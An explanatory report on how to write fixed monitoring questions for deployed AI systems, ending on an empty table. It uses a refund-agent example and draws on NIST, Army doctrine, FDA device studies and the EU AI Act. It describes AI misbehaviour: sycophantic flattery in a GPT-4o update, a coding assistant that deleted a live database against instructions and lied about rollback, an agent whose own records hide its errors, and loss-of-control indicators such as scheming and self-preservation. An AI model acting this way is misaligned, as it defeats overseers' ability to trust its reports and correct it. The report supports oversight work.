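# Standing Questions for Monitoring AI Systems After Release

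## Monitoring after release, and why the questions are fixed first

Post-deployment monitoring is the measurement of an AI system once people have begun to use it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define it broadly in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They wrote the paper for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and NIST published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They count any measurement made once a system is in at least partial working operation, from tracking and evaluation to plain data collection. Their definition covers the system and the components that interact with it directly, but not how widely firms adopt AI or its economic effects.

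A standing question is one that monitoring must keep answering while the system is in use. Someone writes it down before release and names the decision that depends on the answer, such as whether to withdraw a permission or a whole product. The question remains in force until someone formally changes or retires it.

Suppose a retailer puts an AI agent (a language model that can operate software tools) in charge of its customer-service chat and lets it issue refunds without staff approval. The company that built the agent is the developer, and the retailer is the deployer. Before the launch, both want to know whether the agent follows the refund policy. After the launch, the retailer also needs to know when to take away the agent's permission to issue refunds.

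### What tests before release leave out

Most testing takes place before release, under controlled conditions. Rao and colleagues consider such tests valuable but see two limits. AI output can vary even when the input stays the same, so a test only samples a system's behaviour. Real use also brings combinations of people, tools and circumstances that no tester sets up. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that data shift over time, people adjust their behaviour to the system's outputs, and uses turn up that nobody intended. The retailer's customers, for instance, may tell one another which phrasing gets a refund approved. A test before launch is unlikely to include that phrasing, because customers discover it only by dealing with the agent.

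Scale is a separate problem. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may give only safe responses in a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. Even a single shop can face this problem. If the agent discloses another customer's address once in 20,000 conversations, a test of 2,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of showing no case. At 1,000 conversations a day, the retailer should expect about eighteen cases in the first year. Jones and colleagues offer a partial remedy for behaviours that someone has already decided to look for. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the behaviour, and extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities to as many as a thousand times more queries.

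OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, shows what can happen when nobody fixes the monitoring questions before release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update in April 2025 made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Evaluations on stored test material and A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version, had generally looked good, though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but no evaluation in the launch process tracked it. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive user signals and completed the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday it could see that the behaviour was wrong, and on Monday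 it began to restore the earlier version.

### Collecting first or asking first

A team can organise monitoring either by logging whatever is easy to log and looking for patterns, or by fixing a question first and then finding the data that would answer it.

The GPT-4o case gives some support to collecting data before fixing the questions. OpenAI noticed the problem within two days by watching early usage and user feedback, although it had no question about sycophancy on any list. Open-ended monitoring can catch a failure nobody has thought of if the failure is large and users are vocal about it. Participants in NIST's workshops also thought that practitioners don't do enough with the usage data they already have.

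A log holds only what someone chose to record. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about exposure, failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. It concludes that developers should design the evidence together with the claims it may later have to support. If a retailer records the refunds its AI agent pays but not the requests it refuses, no later analysis can establish how often the agent refused valid requests.

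It also helps to decide in advance how to respond once a pattern appears. OpenAI had no prior rule for weighing its testers' unease against good metrics, and it went with the metrics. The company has since committed to treating behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it has only proxy measurements or qualitative signals. Risk managers usually settle such rules early. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adapts a sequence from international standards in which an organisation sets its objectives and its criteria for acceptable risk before it gathers information about how likely and how severe the harm is.

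Asking first has its own practical obstacle, which is that the data often sit with someone else. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, distinguish three kinds of information:

- **Model integration and usage:** which applications and sectors use a model, and how much. The firms that host models usually hold this.
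- **Application usage:** what people do with a particular application, as its logs, user feedback or field tests show it. Application developers usually hold this.
- **Impacts and incidents:** adverse events, near-misses and wider effects on society. Researchers and authorities have to assemble this from incident reports, surveys of affected people and economic indicators.

Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, had earlier framed the three as questions about who uses AI, how they use it, and which harms it causes. A useful answer tends to need more than one kind of information. To learn whether a new model version causes wrongful refusals, the retailer has to combine the host's record of which version ran when, its own log of refusals, and customers' accounts of what they were owed. Stein and colleagues argue for linking information in this way and tying the result to a specific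 corrective measure. They say this rarely happens by itself, for reasons that include user privacy and commercial secrecy. In health care, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides the work between developers, who track drift and stability, and the adopting organisations, which monitor safety in use. It notes that data silos can hinder monitoring across organisations.

A serious objection to fixing the questions first is that nobody knows in advance which data will prove informative. Stein and colleagues therefore advise governments to proceed in rounds, requesting a data point, analysing it, judging its usefulness, and using what they learn to develop new lines of inquiry. Standing questions are compatible with this approach as long as someone can revise them. A deployer will still want some open-ended logging, since it cannot write a question about a failure it has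 not imagined. Fixed questions ensure that certain data will exist and that a named person has to act on them.

### Six categories and their questions

NIST AI 800-4 is the most systematic survey of what practitioners want from monitoring. Rao and colleagues started with 23 papers and a draft set of categories, then held three workshops in April and May 2025 with federal agencies, companies, academics and civil society. The attendance figures for the workshops are 33, 26 and 157, although the text elsewhere gives a total of more than 250. The literature review grew to 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme and used the same categories for excerpts from the papers. The survey is good evidence of what people in the field find difficult, but it does not test whether any monitoring method works. The workshop quotations come from notes because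 nobody recorded the sessions.

Each of the six categories comes with a question. The right-hand column below applies it to the refund agent.

| Category | Question in Rao and colleagues | What the retailer would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | How many wrong refunds are too many? |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | After how long an outage do staff take over? |
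| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Must a refused customer learn the reason? |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | How much fraud ends the refund permission? |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Which country's consumer law applies? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | What could one shop observe that bears on this? |

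These are useful headings for a field of work, and Rao and colleagues offer them as a shared vocabulary, but they are too broad to decide particular cases. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 refund requests in a month and gets 9,600 right. Of the 400 mistakes, 300 are refunds it should not have paid, averaging £40 each, and 100 are refusals of valid claims. Does the system work as intended? A manager who remembers that human staff got 94% right will say yes. A finance director who had decided to accept losses of up to £10,000 a month will say no, because the wrong payments total £12,000. They agree on the figures but have no threshold, meaning a value agreed beforehand at which the retailer acts. Workshop participants noticed the same gap. They asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction.

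The open questions that Rao and colleagues collected fall under five headings. Under purpose, participants asked what role monitoring plays in overall risk management and how it differs from an audit. Under responsibility, they asked who should monitor and who must fix the problems monitoring finds. Under scope, they asked whether existing metrics suffice and whether the level of risk or the particular use should determine what to measure. Under cadence, one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Under methods, participants asked which measurements carry over from testing to live use and how to combine automated checks with human ones.

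A well-made standing question settles part of this list. Its purpose is to inform a particular decision, its scope is whatever bears on that decision, and its cadence depends on how quickly someone would have to make it. If the retailer could lose £12,000 in a month, a yearly review is too slow. Somebody has to settle responsibility and methods separately.

### The streetlight effect and Goodhart's law

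Workshop participants named two further obstacles, which Rao and colleagues record as major challenges even where an organisation has balanced its incentives carefully.

The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where data are readily available instead of where the answer is likely to be. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) tested it in an online experiment, reported in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*. Groups of players chose twice among five options of unknown value and saw all the first-round results before choosing again. When the experimenters disclosed the value of one middling option before the first round, the chance of finding the best outcome fell by 56%, because players settled for the known option and left the exploring to others. The figure does not apply to a monitoring team, since the mechanism depends on people being able to profit from one another's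 searches, but a team faces the same temptation to stop at tolerable data. One workshop participant saw a similar problem in AI incident monitoring, which depends heavily on news coverage. At the retailer, the convenient data are complaints. If 40 of the 100 wrongly refused customers complain, and nobody complains about an undeserved refund, the complaints file contains only 40 of the month's 400 mistakes, all of them wrongful refusals.

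Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become unreliable once people steer by it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording: a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The GPT-4o update is a plausible case. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check, and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

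Fixing questions in advance helps against the streetlight effect, the tendency to look where data is easiest to find. A team that starts from the decision whether to withdraw the refund permission will ask about undeserved payments, find that the complaints file doesn't cover them, and have a reason to pay for a sample of manual checks. The protection is incomplete, because a team that knows its logs well may write only questions the logs can answer, and a list of questions can itself draw attention away from problems it leaves out. OpenAI, for example, had evaluations that could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users and did not cover sycophancy.

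A fixed question can make Goodhart's law a bigger problem, because everyone concerned knows the target beforehand and it doesn't change. Suppose the retailer's standing question is whether complaints about refusals stay below 20 a month. The developer makes the agent grant refunds more readily. Wrongful refusals drop from 100 to 25 and complaints from 40 to 10, so the answer changes from no to yes. Meanwhile, undeserved refunds double to 600, total mistakes rise from 400 to 625, and the monthly loss goes from £12,000 to £24,000. A question about all wrong decisions, with complaints as one of several indicators, would have been harder to satisfy in this way.

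### Precedents, and a difficulty they did not have

Other fields have long fixed their questions first. Military staffs write intelligence requirements, which state what a commander needs to know for a coming decision and so guide what the staff collect. The US Food and Drug Administration can order the maker of a medical device to study it after it reaches the market to answer a question the agency has set. Drug companies write safety plans that set out what is still uncertain about a medicine at approval and how they intend to find out.

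In these fields, the object of study does not usually keep the records. A drug does not report its own side effects, and an enemy army may try to deceive observers but does not write their reports. The refund agent, however, summarises each conversation, records the reason for each refund and decides which customers reach a person. When it wrongly accepts that a parcel arrived damaged, it also records "damaged" as the reason, so the payment looks correct to anyone who reads the record. If that happens with 250 of the 300 undeserved refunds, a reviewer who works from the agent's records will find 50, or 0.5% of requests, when the true rate is 3%. A retailer that had promised to withdraw the permission at 1% would leave it in place, despite having the right question, a threshold and a complete set of records, because the records would repeat the agent's mistakes.

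## How to write a question that monitoring can answer

Before the launch, the retailer's director asks, "Is the refund agent safe?" Monitoring cannot answer that question because people will interpret "safe" differently. A security engineer will think of stolen accounts, a lawyer of customers who never got the money the shop owed them, and an accountant of refunds the shop should not have paid. Each could collect data for a year without the director learning whether to intervene.

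Suppose the agent makes 40,000 refund decisions a month. A usable replacement would be "Do more than 1 in 1,000 of its refund decisions break policy in any month?" If the answer is yes, which at this volume means more than 40 breaches, the agent can no longer issue refunds unsupervised. The new question is narrower than the old one, so leaked addresses and rude replies would need their own questions. But two people with the same evidence should reach the same answer and know what happens as a result.

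Soldiers and software engineers worked out most of the steps for turning the first kind of question into the second long before anyone monitored AI agents.

### Priority intelligence requirements

A military commander has few scouts, aircraft and listening posts, and could use them to investigate almost anything. The US Army therefore has commanders choose a small number of priority intelligence requirements, which are questions about the enemy or the surroundings that take priority because decisions depend on them. The procedure comes from *Plan Requirements and Assess Collection* (2014), a manual for intelligence and operations staffs that the Army has since revised.

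In one of the manual's examples, a commander needs to know which hostile cells are behind attacks that destabilise an area. The staff divide this into smaller questions, such as where the leaders operate and who supports them. They then list indicators, which are pieces of information that point towards or away from an answer, such as heavier traffic into remote places or rented houses that nobody lives in. Indicators help analysts recognise a pattern, but Cline, Evans and Harrington (2025) point out in *Priority Intelligence Requirement Management in Divisions and Corps* that indicators are not specific enough to direct collection. The staff therefore write specific information requirements, each with a place and a time, and match them to whoever can make the observation. For example, a patrol might have to report which newly rented houses on one street show lights after dark this week.

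Before a question enters the collection plan, the staff check that it is necessary, feasible and complete. It is unnecessary if a database already holds the answer, and infeasible if no available unit could collect the information in time and in enough detail. A complete question states who needs the result, what activity to look for, where, when and why. It also states a deadline, the "latest time information is of value". The staff plan backwards from when the decision will be made, leaving time to pass on the answer, analyse the material, collect it and issue the orders.

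*Developing Priority Intelligence Requirements*, an appendix to an earlier Army manual, gives the clearest example of linking a question to a decision. A division's engineer has to choose equipment for breaching obstacles, and at first asks what kind of obstacle system a brigade will meet at its objective. He works out that the enemy is likely to use one of four systems, and that only type C would make him change his usual mix of equipment. So he asks instead whether the enemy will use type C there. The staff can then concentrate on the features that distinguish type C, but they will know less about the other three systems if the plan changes.

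The same appendix addresses the objection that some questions matter without leading to any action, such as whether the enemy will use chemical weapons. It says that a staff who care about the answer should prepare their response, for instance by deciding beforehand where to send decontamination units. A retailer that asks whether its agent has disclosed a customer's address could likewise decide beforehand what to do if it has.

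Even with a doctrine, units often struggle to write, refine and assess these requirements, according to Cline and colleagues. Observers of Army training exercises have reported underdeveloped questions and infrequent updates. Unclear responsibilities also lead sections to duplicate one another's work.

### Goal, question, metric

Software engineers, by contrast, could measure too much. In *A Methodology for Collecting Valid Software Engineering Data*, Basili and Weiss (1982) set out to evaluate software development methods, starting with the claims people made for each one. Their approach grew into the Goal Question Metric method, which was first used to evaluate defects in projects at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center.

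*The Goal Question Metric Approach*, by Basili, Caldiera and Rombach, describes three levels. The top level is a goal, which names a purpose, an issue, an object and a viewpoint. Questions at the second level break the issue into components, and each question has metrics, the data that answer it. In the paper's example, the goal is to improve (purpose) the timeliness (issue) of processing change requests (object) as the project manager sees it (viewpoint). One question is how fast the processing is now, and its metrics include the average time and the percentage of cases beyond an upper limit. Another question is whether performance is improving, which the team measures by dividing the current average time by the baseline average and multiplying by 100, so a fall from ten days to eight gives 80.

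Basili and colleagues insist that measurement must work from the top down, starting with a goal. Software has many observable features, from lines of code to the severity of failures, and without a goal nobody can tell which to measure or how to interpret the result. For example, a refund agent's conversations may get shorter because it has become more efficient or because it has begun to turn customers away.

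The viewpoint matters because some metrics, such as user satisfaction, depend on who does the judging, while others, such as staff hours, do not. Basili's slides, *Goal/Question/Metric Paradigm*, explain the purpose as "how the results will be used", which is close to the Army's insistence on a decision. But the worked example doesn't specify a decision. Its stated purpose, "improve", is an aspiration, and whether current performance is satisfactory depends on the project manager's own rating. A manager under pressure to ship could rate almost any performance as satisfactory.

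The evidence for the method is weaker than its reputation suggests. Basili and colleagues list NASA, Hewlett-Packard, Motorola and Coopers & Lybrand among its users, which shows that organisations adopted it but not that they made better decisions. *Measurement Frameworks and Standards* attributes the failure of many software metrics programmes to poor or absent objectives. That is a reason to try the method, but it is not a test of whether it works.

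### The parts of the question, filled in

Army doctrine gives good guidance on the decision, the deadline and the person responsible, while Goal Question Metric gives good guidance on the claim, the object and the measurements. A standing question needs all six, plus a numerical threshold that triggers the decision. The retailer might write its question as follows.

| Part | The retailer's entry |
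|---|---|
| Decision served | Withdraw the agent's authority to issue refunds unsupervised; staff then approve each one |
| Claim tested | The developer's claim that the agent follows the written refund policy in at least 99.9% of decisions |
| Population of uses | Every request in the web chat that the agent itself grants, partly grants or refuses, about 40,000 a month; cases it hands to staff do not count |
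| Indicator | A decision that the policy in force that day did not allow, including goodwill payments outside the policy |
| Threshold | More than 1 in 1,000 in a calendar month |
| Data source | A random sample that staff decide afresh from payment, order and parcel-tracking records and the customer's own messages, without seeing the agent's summary |
| Owner | The head of customer service takes the decision; an analyst in internal audit delivers the answer |
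| Cadence | Monthly |
| Latest useful date | The tenth of the following month |
| Conditions for retirement | The agent permanently loses its refund authority, or the head of customer service signs off a replacement question |

If the decision is missing, no answer requires anyone to act. Suppose the reviewers put May's breaches at 60. If the first row is filled in, staff start approving refunds. If it is empty, everyone can agree that the agent has passed its limit and still leave it running.

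A developer's claim about an agent determines which results count as failures. A developer that promised only an "accurate" agent can explain away any bad result by saying it meant something else. That is harder if it promised that the agent would follow a written policy 99.9% of the time. But a good result would then show only that the agent follows the policy, so an agent that faithfully applies a harsh policy would pass.

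If a question doesn't specify which decisions it covers, people can argue about the denominator. Suppose the agent breaks policy 50 times in 40,000 decisions, or 1.25 times per 1,000, and hands another 20,000 cases to staff. If the developer counts the handovers as decisions, the rate falls to 0.83, which is under the limit, and the agent keeps its authority. An average over all decisions can also hide a high breach rate in one group. If 30 breaches occur among 2,000 gift orders and only five among the other 38,000 decisions, the total is under the limit even though the agent breaks policy on 1.5% of gift orders. A retailer that cares about gift orders needs a separate question about them.

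Without an agreed indicator, reviewers count different things. One month there might be 30 clear breaches and 20 cases in which the agent gave an annoyed customer a small goodwill payment that the policy doesn't mention. A reviewer who accepts the goodwill payments counts 30 breaches, and a stricter colleague counts 50. The agent loses its authority only with the higher count, so the retailer has to decide in writing before launch whether these payments are breaches.

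The threshold is the hardest entry to defend. If staff approval costs £1.50 per decision, having staff approve all 40,000 costs £60,000 a month. If the average breach costs the shop £40, that step would save money only above 1,500 breaches, or 3.75% of decisions, even if the staff never made a mistake. A finance director could fairly object to spending £60,000 to prevent losses of about £1,600. The retailer has two reasons for the stricter figure. It gave up staff approval because it relied on the developer's claim, and customers whose valid requests the agent refuses lose money however much the shop saves. These reasons may not persuade the finance director, but without a threshold the two sides would have the argument only after a bad month, when they already knew the result.

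"In any month" also needs care. If 25 breaches fall in the second half of June and 30 in the first half of July, a rolling thirty-day count reaches 55, while both calendar months may stay below 40. The retailer uses calendar months because its accounts close that way, and accepts that it may miss such a cluster.

When a question names no data source, people tend to use whichever log is easiest to get. Here that would be the agent's own record of why it paid, which can repeat the agent's mistakes. The U.S. Army recommends using different kinds of sources, partly because an enemy finds it harder to deceive all of them. The agent does not write the parcel-tracking data, so a reviewer can use them to check whether a "lost" parcel arrived. The number of cases reviewers need depends on how rare breaches are.

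Each question needs two owners, one who makes the decision and one who supplies the answer. Army doctrine has a similar division, in which the intelligence staff manage the questions but only the commander approves them, and the retailer also separates the two roles. If nobody owns the decision, the analyst can report 60 breaches every month to a shared inbox. If the head of customer service did both jobs, she would be measuring a system whose savings show up in her own budget.

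Cadence is how often the retailer asks the question, and the latest useful date is the last day an answer can still help. With no cadence, the check takes place after launch and then whenever someone remembers it. The latest useful date depends on the decision the answer will inform. Suppose the retailer needs two weeks to bring in people who can approve refunds, and its biggest sale is at the end of November. An answer about October that arrives on 10 November still leaves time to hire. One that arrives on 25 November may be more thorough, but it would be too late to hire, and the agent would stay in charge of refunds during the sale. To have the answer by 10 November, someone has to draw the sample on 1 or 2 November, because the reviewers need about a week and the analyst needs a day to check the figures.

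Army staff delete a requirement once they have satisfied it, but one good month doesn't satisfy a standing question, because the customers, the policy and the model can all change by the next. A standing question still needs conditions for retirement, or it stays on the list after the decision it informs is settled. If staff approval is already permanently required for every refund, a monthly check on whether to introduce it wastes the reviewers' time. The opposite mistake is to let a question lapse unnoticed when the developer replaces the model, which is when the retailer most needs it.

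### Two versions that fail

The first bad version, "Is the agent accurate and fair to customers?", contains two questions, and their answers can differ. The agent might break policy only 20 times in a month, but every time by refusing a customer who writes poor English. A contributor to Small Wars Journal warns military staffs about the same fault, using the example of a requirement that combines when and where an enemy commander will use his fixing force, the troops who pin an opponent in place. The contributor suggests asking *how* he will use them. That reads better, but "how" still covers both questions. It is safer to do what the engineer does in the obstacle example, which is to find out which answer would change the plan and ask about that.

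The second is "Did customers rate refund chats above 4.2 out of 5 last quarter?" It has a number, a data source and a period, and two analysts would agree on the answer, but no decision depends on it. The rating also has little to do with whether the agent follows policy. As with a target for complaints, it can improve when the agent pays refunds it should refuse.

### Indications and warning for loss of control

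The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has applied the military approach to a much larger question, loss of control of AI. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines this as a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the outcome. The paper uses the indications-and-warning method, which American intelligence staffs developed in the Cold War to anticipate events such as missile launches.

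The method separates an indicator from an indication. An indicator is a behaviour that would suggest movement towards loss of control if a system showed it. An indication is a documented occurrence of that behaviour, in a laboratory or in real use. For the refund agent, "splits one large refund into several to stay under its limit" would be an indicator, and a record of three such payments to one customer would be an indication. The distinction is useful because it makes a team write down what it is looking for before anything happens.

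Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators and suggest signs for some of them.

| Indicator | Behaviour | Suggested sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursues goals its operators did not intend while appearing to comply | Missing or inconsistent reasoning traces, invented rationales |
| Manipulation | Finds and exploits vulnerable users or weak oversight | None beyond the behaviour |
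| Deception | Systematically creates false beliefs in people | Outputs that differ between controlled and real use |
| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | None beyond the behaviour |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Seeks access, tools or data beyond its limits | Odd network connections or permission requests |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training | Failure in new settings after success in training |
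| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually loses its safety properties in use | For the extreme case of self-modification, unlogged changes to the model |

Several of these are explanations of behaviour more than observations. One documented indication is an analysis of over 7,700 AI-generated code files, which found security vulnerabilities in about 12% of them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues classify this as goal misgeneralisation but also note that models inherit flaws from the public code they learn from. Another analyst could reasonably attribute the vulnerabilities to poor training data and record no indication.

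The framework then sets six warning levels, numbered 0 to 5, although they are introduced as five. At Level 0 nobody has observed any indication, and at Level 1 indications occur only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that converge on one indicator. Level 3 applies when incidents form a consistent pattern across deployments, or when two or more indicators occur in the same system. The description of Level 4 lists widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5 control has fundamentally failed and there is harm at scale.

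None of the levels is tied to a decision. The schema's stated aim is to establish "clear thresholds for escalated response", but it has columns for severity and description and none for action. A government that concluded the world had moved from Level 2 to Level 3 could not tell from the schema who should do what. The institute plans further publications on mitigation, which may fill the gap.

Two analysts also would not reliably choose the same level. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a coding assistant that in 2025 deleted a live database during a code freeze, against explicit instructions, then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that a rollback was impossible. They call the event isolated and quickly contained, which puts it at Level 2. But they also see deception, self-preservation and scheming in behaviour of this kind. Two indicators in one system are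 enough for Level 3, and three in a single case, with concealment and real damage, match most of the description of Level 4. The wording doesn't make clear whether a case must match every item in that description to reach Level 4.

The population and the period are missing too. A level could describe one system, one company or the whole world, and because indications never expire, nobody could say when to move back down. The institute reports that all seven indicators have already appeared in settings that include production. By its own definitions, this rules out Levels 0 and 1, but the institute declines to say which level applies today.

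A rough scale may be good enough for briefing officials who are new to the subject, but an organisation that has to act would do better to write a question about one indicator. A company that uses coding agents could ask, "In the past 90 days, has any agent with write access to our live systems given its operators false information about an error it made?" If a reviewer confirms one case from the system logs, the head of engineering withdraws write access the same day. Both analysts would answer yes in the case of the deleted database, whichever level they had chosen.

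## Questions set by regulators

A retailer that writes its own monitoring question can make it easy, because it chooses the indicator and the threshold and doesn't have to show either to anyone. Governments have taken away some of that freedom, to widely varying degrees, from companies whose products can injure people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can write the question for a medical device and order the manufacturer to answer it. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the European Union drafts the list of open questions itself but needs the regulator to approve it. The EU's AI Act requires the developers of certain systems to monitor them after release but lets the developers choose most of the questions.

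### Medical devices

Section 522 of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA order a manufacturer to keep studying a device that is on the market. According to the FDA's *Postmarket Surveillance Under Section 522* (2022), the agency can issue the order when it approves or clears the device, or at any later time. The power covers only the two higher of the three US risk classes. The FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Program* adds that the device must meet at least one of four conditions:

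- its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health;
- the FDA expects significant use in children;
- it is meant to stay in the body for more than a year;
- it sustains or supports life outside hospitals and similar facilities.

The process starts with a public health question, which may come from injury reports, published research or a doubt that remained when the device went on sale. If FDA staff conclude that a study is the right way to answer the question, they put it in an order. The manufacturer then has 30 days to submit a plan for answering it. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the plan would produce useful data and whether the person in charge is qualified. Surveillance must begin within 15 months of the order. The FDA can usually require no more than 36 months of surveillance, unless the manufacturer agrees to a longer period or the device is for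 children.

Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer needs the FDA's written permission for any change that would affect the nature or validity of the data. Without this rule, a company could agree to answer a hard question and then make it easier, for instance by dropping the hospitals with the worst results. A manufacturer that ignores an order is selling a misbranded device, which is illegal.

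The orders on duodenoscopes are an example of this procedure. A duodenoscope is a flexible instrument that doctors pass through the mouth into the top of the small intestine. Hospitals reuse it, and its moving tip is hard to clean. After outbreaks of drug-resistant infections among patients, the FDA sent orders in October 2015 to Olympus, Fujifilm and Pentax, the three companies that sold duodenoscopes in the United States. It wanted to know whether hospital staff could understand and follow the cleaning instructions, and what share of the instruments still carried live microbes after cleaning.

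All three companies fell behind with the studies, and in March 2018 the FDA sent them warning letters. In April 2019 it reported that up to 5.4% of properly collected samples had tested positive for organisms of high concern, meaning those most often associated with disease. That August it recommended that hospitals move to designs with disposable parts. The manufacturers had already tested their cleaning instructions in laboratories. The FDA asked how well the instructions worked in hospitals, where they were most likely to fail. But the 5.4% figure came three and a half years after the order, and doctors kept using the instruments on patients in the meantime.

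The FDA publishes each study's description, results and status in a database and notes whether the manufacturer's reports are on time, so anyone can see which question a company has to answer. Users can search by manufacturer, device name or order number and sort by medical specialty, but they cannot filter for devices that contain AI. To find out whether an AI device has received an order, they have to look it up by name. The four conditions do not exclude software. A program that reads brain scans for signs of stroke could qualify under the first, because a missed stroke can kill.

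### Medicines and the list of missing information

A company that applies to sell a new medicine in the EU must submit a risk management plan, which sorts the medicine's safety concerns into three lists. The first plan for Comirnaty, the Covid-19 vaccine from BioNTech and Pfizer that the EU authorised in December 2020, had entries in all three.

| List | What belongs on it | Entry in the first Comirnaty plan |
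|---|---|---|
| Important identified risks | Harms that good evidence links to the medicine | Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction |
| Important potential risks | Harms that there is some reason to suspect, without confirmation | A worse course of Covid-19 in people who catch it after vaccination |
| Missing information | Groups of patients or kinds of use about which too little is known | Pregnancy and breastfeeding, frail patients, long-term safety |

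The third list covers missing information. Companies tend to leave pregnant women out of the main trials, so when a medicine goes on sale there may be no evidence about whether it harms them. Unless the plan lists this gap, a year without alarming reports can be mistaken for evidence of safety, even if hardly any pregnant women took the medicine. The company must say what it will do about the gap, such as running a new study or following up ordinary reports more closely, and the entry stays in the plan until the regulator agrees to remove it. If the data show a harm, the entry moves to one of the other lists.

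This fully qualifies as a standing question, and it exists because of what the company doesn't know. The developer of the refund agent could do the same. If all its test conversations were in English, it would list "requests in Polish" as missing information. Someone would then have to check a batch of Polish conversations, even if no Polish-speaking customer had complained.

The list of missing information covers only the gaps that someone has noticed, as Comirnaty also shows. In July 2021 the EU's medicines regulator concluded that the vaccine could, very rarely, cause inflammation of the heart muscle or of the membrane around it. Neither condition was on any of the three lists in the first plan. The signal came from case reports that doctors and health authorities had collected even though the company had not listed either condition.

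### What the AI Act requires of a monitoring plan

Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act govern monitoring and incident reports for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or because it is a safety component of a product regulated under the laws in Annex I, such as a medical device or a lift. Refunds for online shoppers are on neither list, so the two articles would not apply to the retailer's agent.

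Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording of Article 72. The developer must set up a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. The monitoring system must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the AI system's performance for as long as the AI system is in use. Where relevant, this includes how it interacts with other AI systems. The data may come from deployers or other sources. The monitoring system must be based on a post-market monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation.

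The article names one question that the data must allow the developer to answer, which is whether the system still meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2. Those requirements cover matters such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The Act's definition of post-market monitoring also gives the purpose, which is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The law therefore provides the claim to test and, in general terms, the decision the test informs, but no threshold, data source or schedule.

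The developer sets the standard for accuracy. The Act requires an "appropriate" level and obliges the developer to declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. Suppose one company declares that its recruitment software ranks candidates correctly 85% of the time, and a competitor declares 95%. If both products turn out to be right 90% of the time, only the competitor will find a failure when it monitors its product.

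Article 72 also has no equivalent to the list of missing information in a medicine's plan. Elsewhere, the Act requires developers to analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks, which roughly correspond to the plan's first two lists. But no provision requires them to record which groups or uses they have no evidence about.

### The template that became voluntary

The original Act would have brought the regulator closer to specifying the questions. It required the European Commission to adopt, by 2 February 2026, a legally binding implementing act with a template for the monitoring plan and a list of the elements that every plan had to include.

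The Commission's proposal to simplify the AI Act would have replaced the template with guidance. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, withdraws the power to adopt a binding template. But it requires the Commission to publish guidance, "including a template", by 2 September 2027. The preamble describes this template as voluntary and gives flexibility as one reason for the change, because developers can fit their monitoring to their own organisation.

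That is a reasonable argument for letting a ten-person company run its monitoring differently from a multinational, but a weaker one for letting each company choose the elements of its plan. The binding list of elements disappeared along with the template, so an authority that receives plans for two rival recruitment systems may find that they have no indicator in common.

### When Articles 72 and 73 start to apply

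The amendment makes it harder to establish when Articles 72 and 73 began to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026. The amendment postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading they have applied since August 2026.

However, they have very little to apply to until Sections 1 and 2 of Chapter III take effect. Section 1 contains the rule that makes a system high-risk, and Section 2 contains the requirements that developers must check under Article 72. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, accordingly tells firms that the duty to report serious incidents starts on 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. This is the more workable reading, and the same logic covers Article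 72, although this is not explicit in the amendment.

| System | When monitoring and incident duties take practical effect, on this reading |
|---|---|
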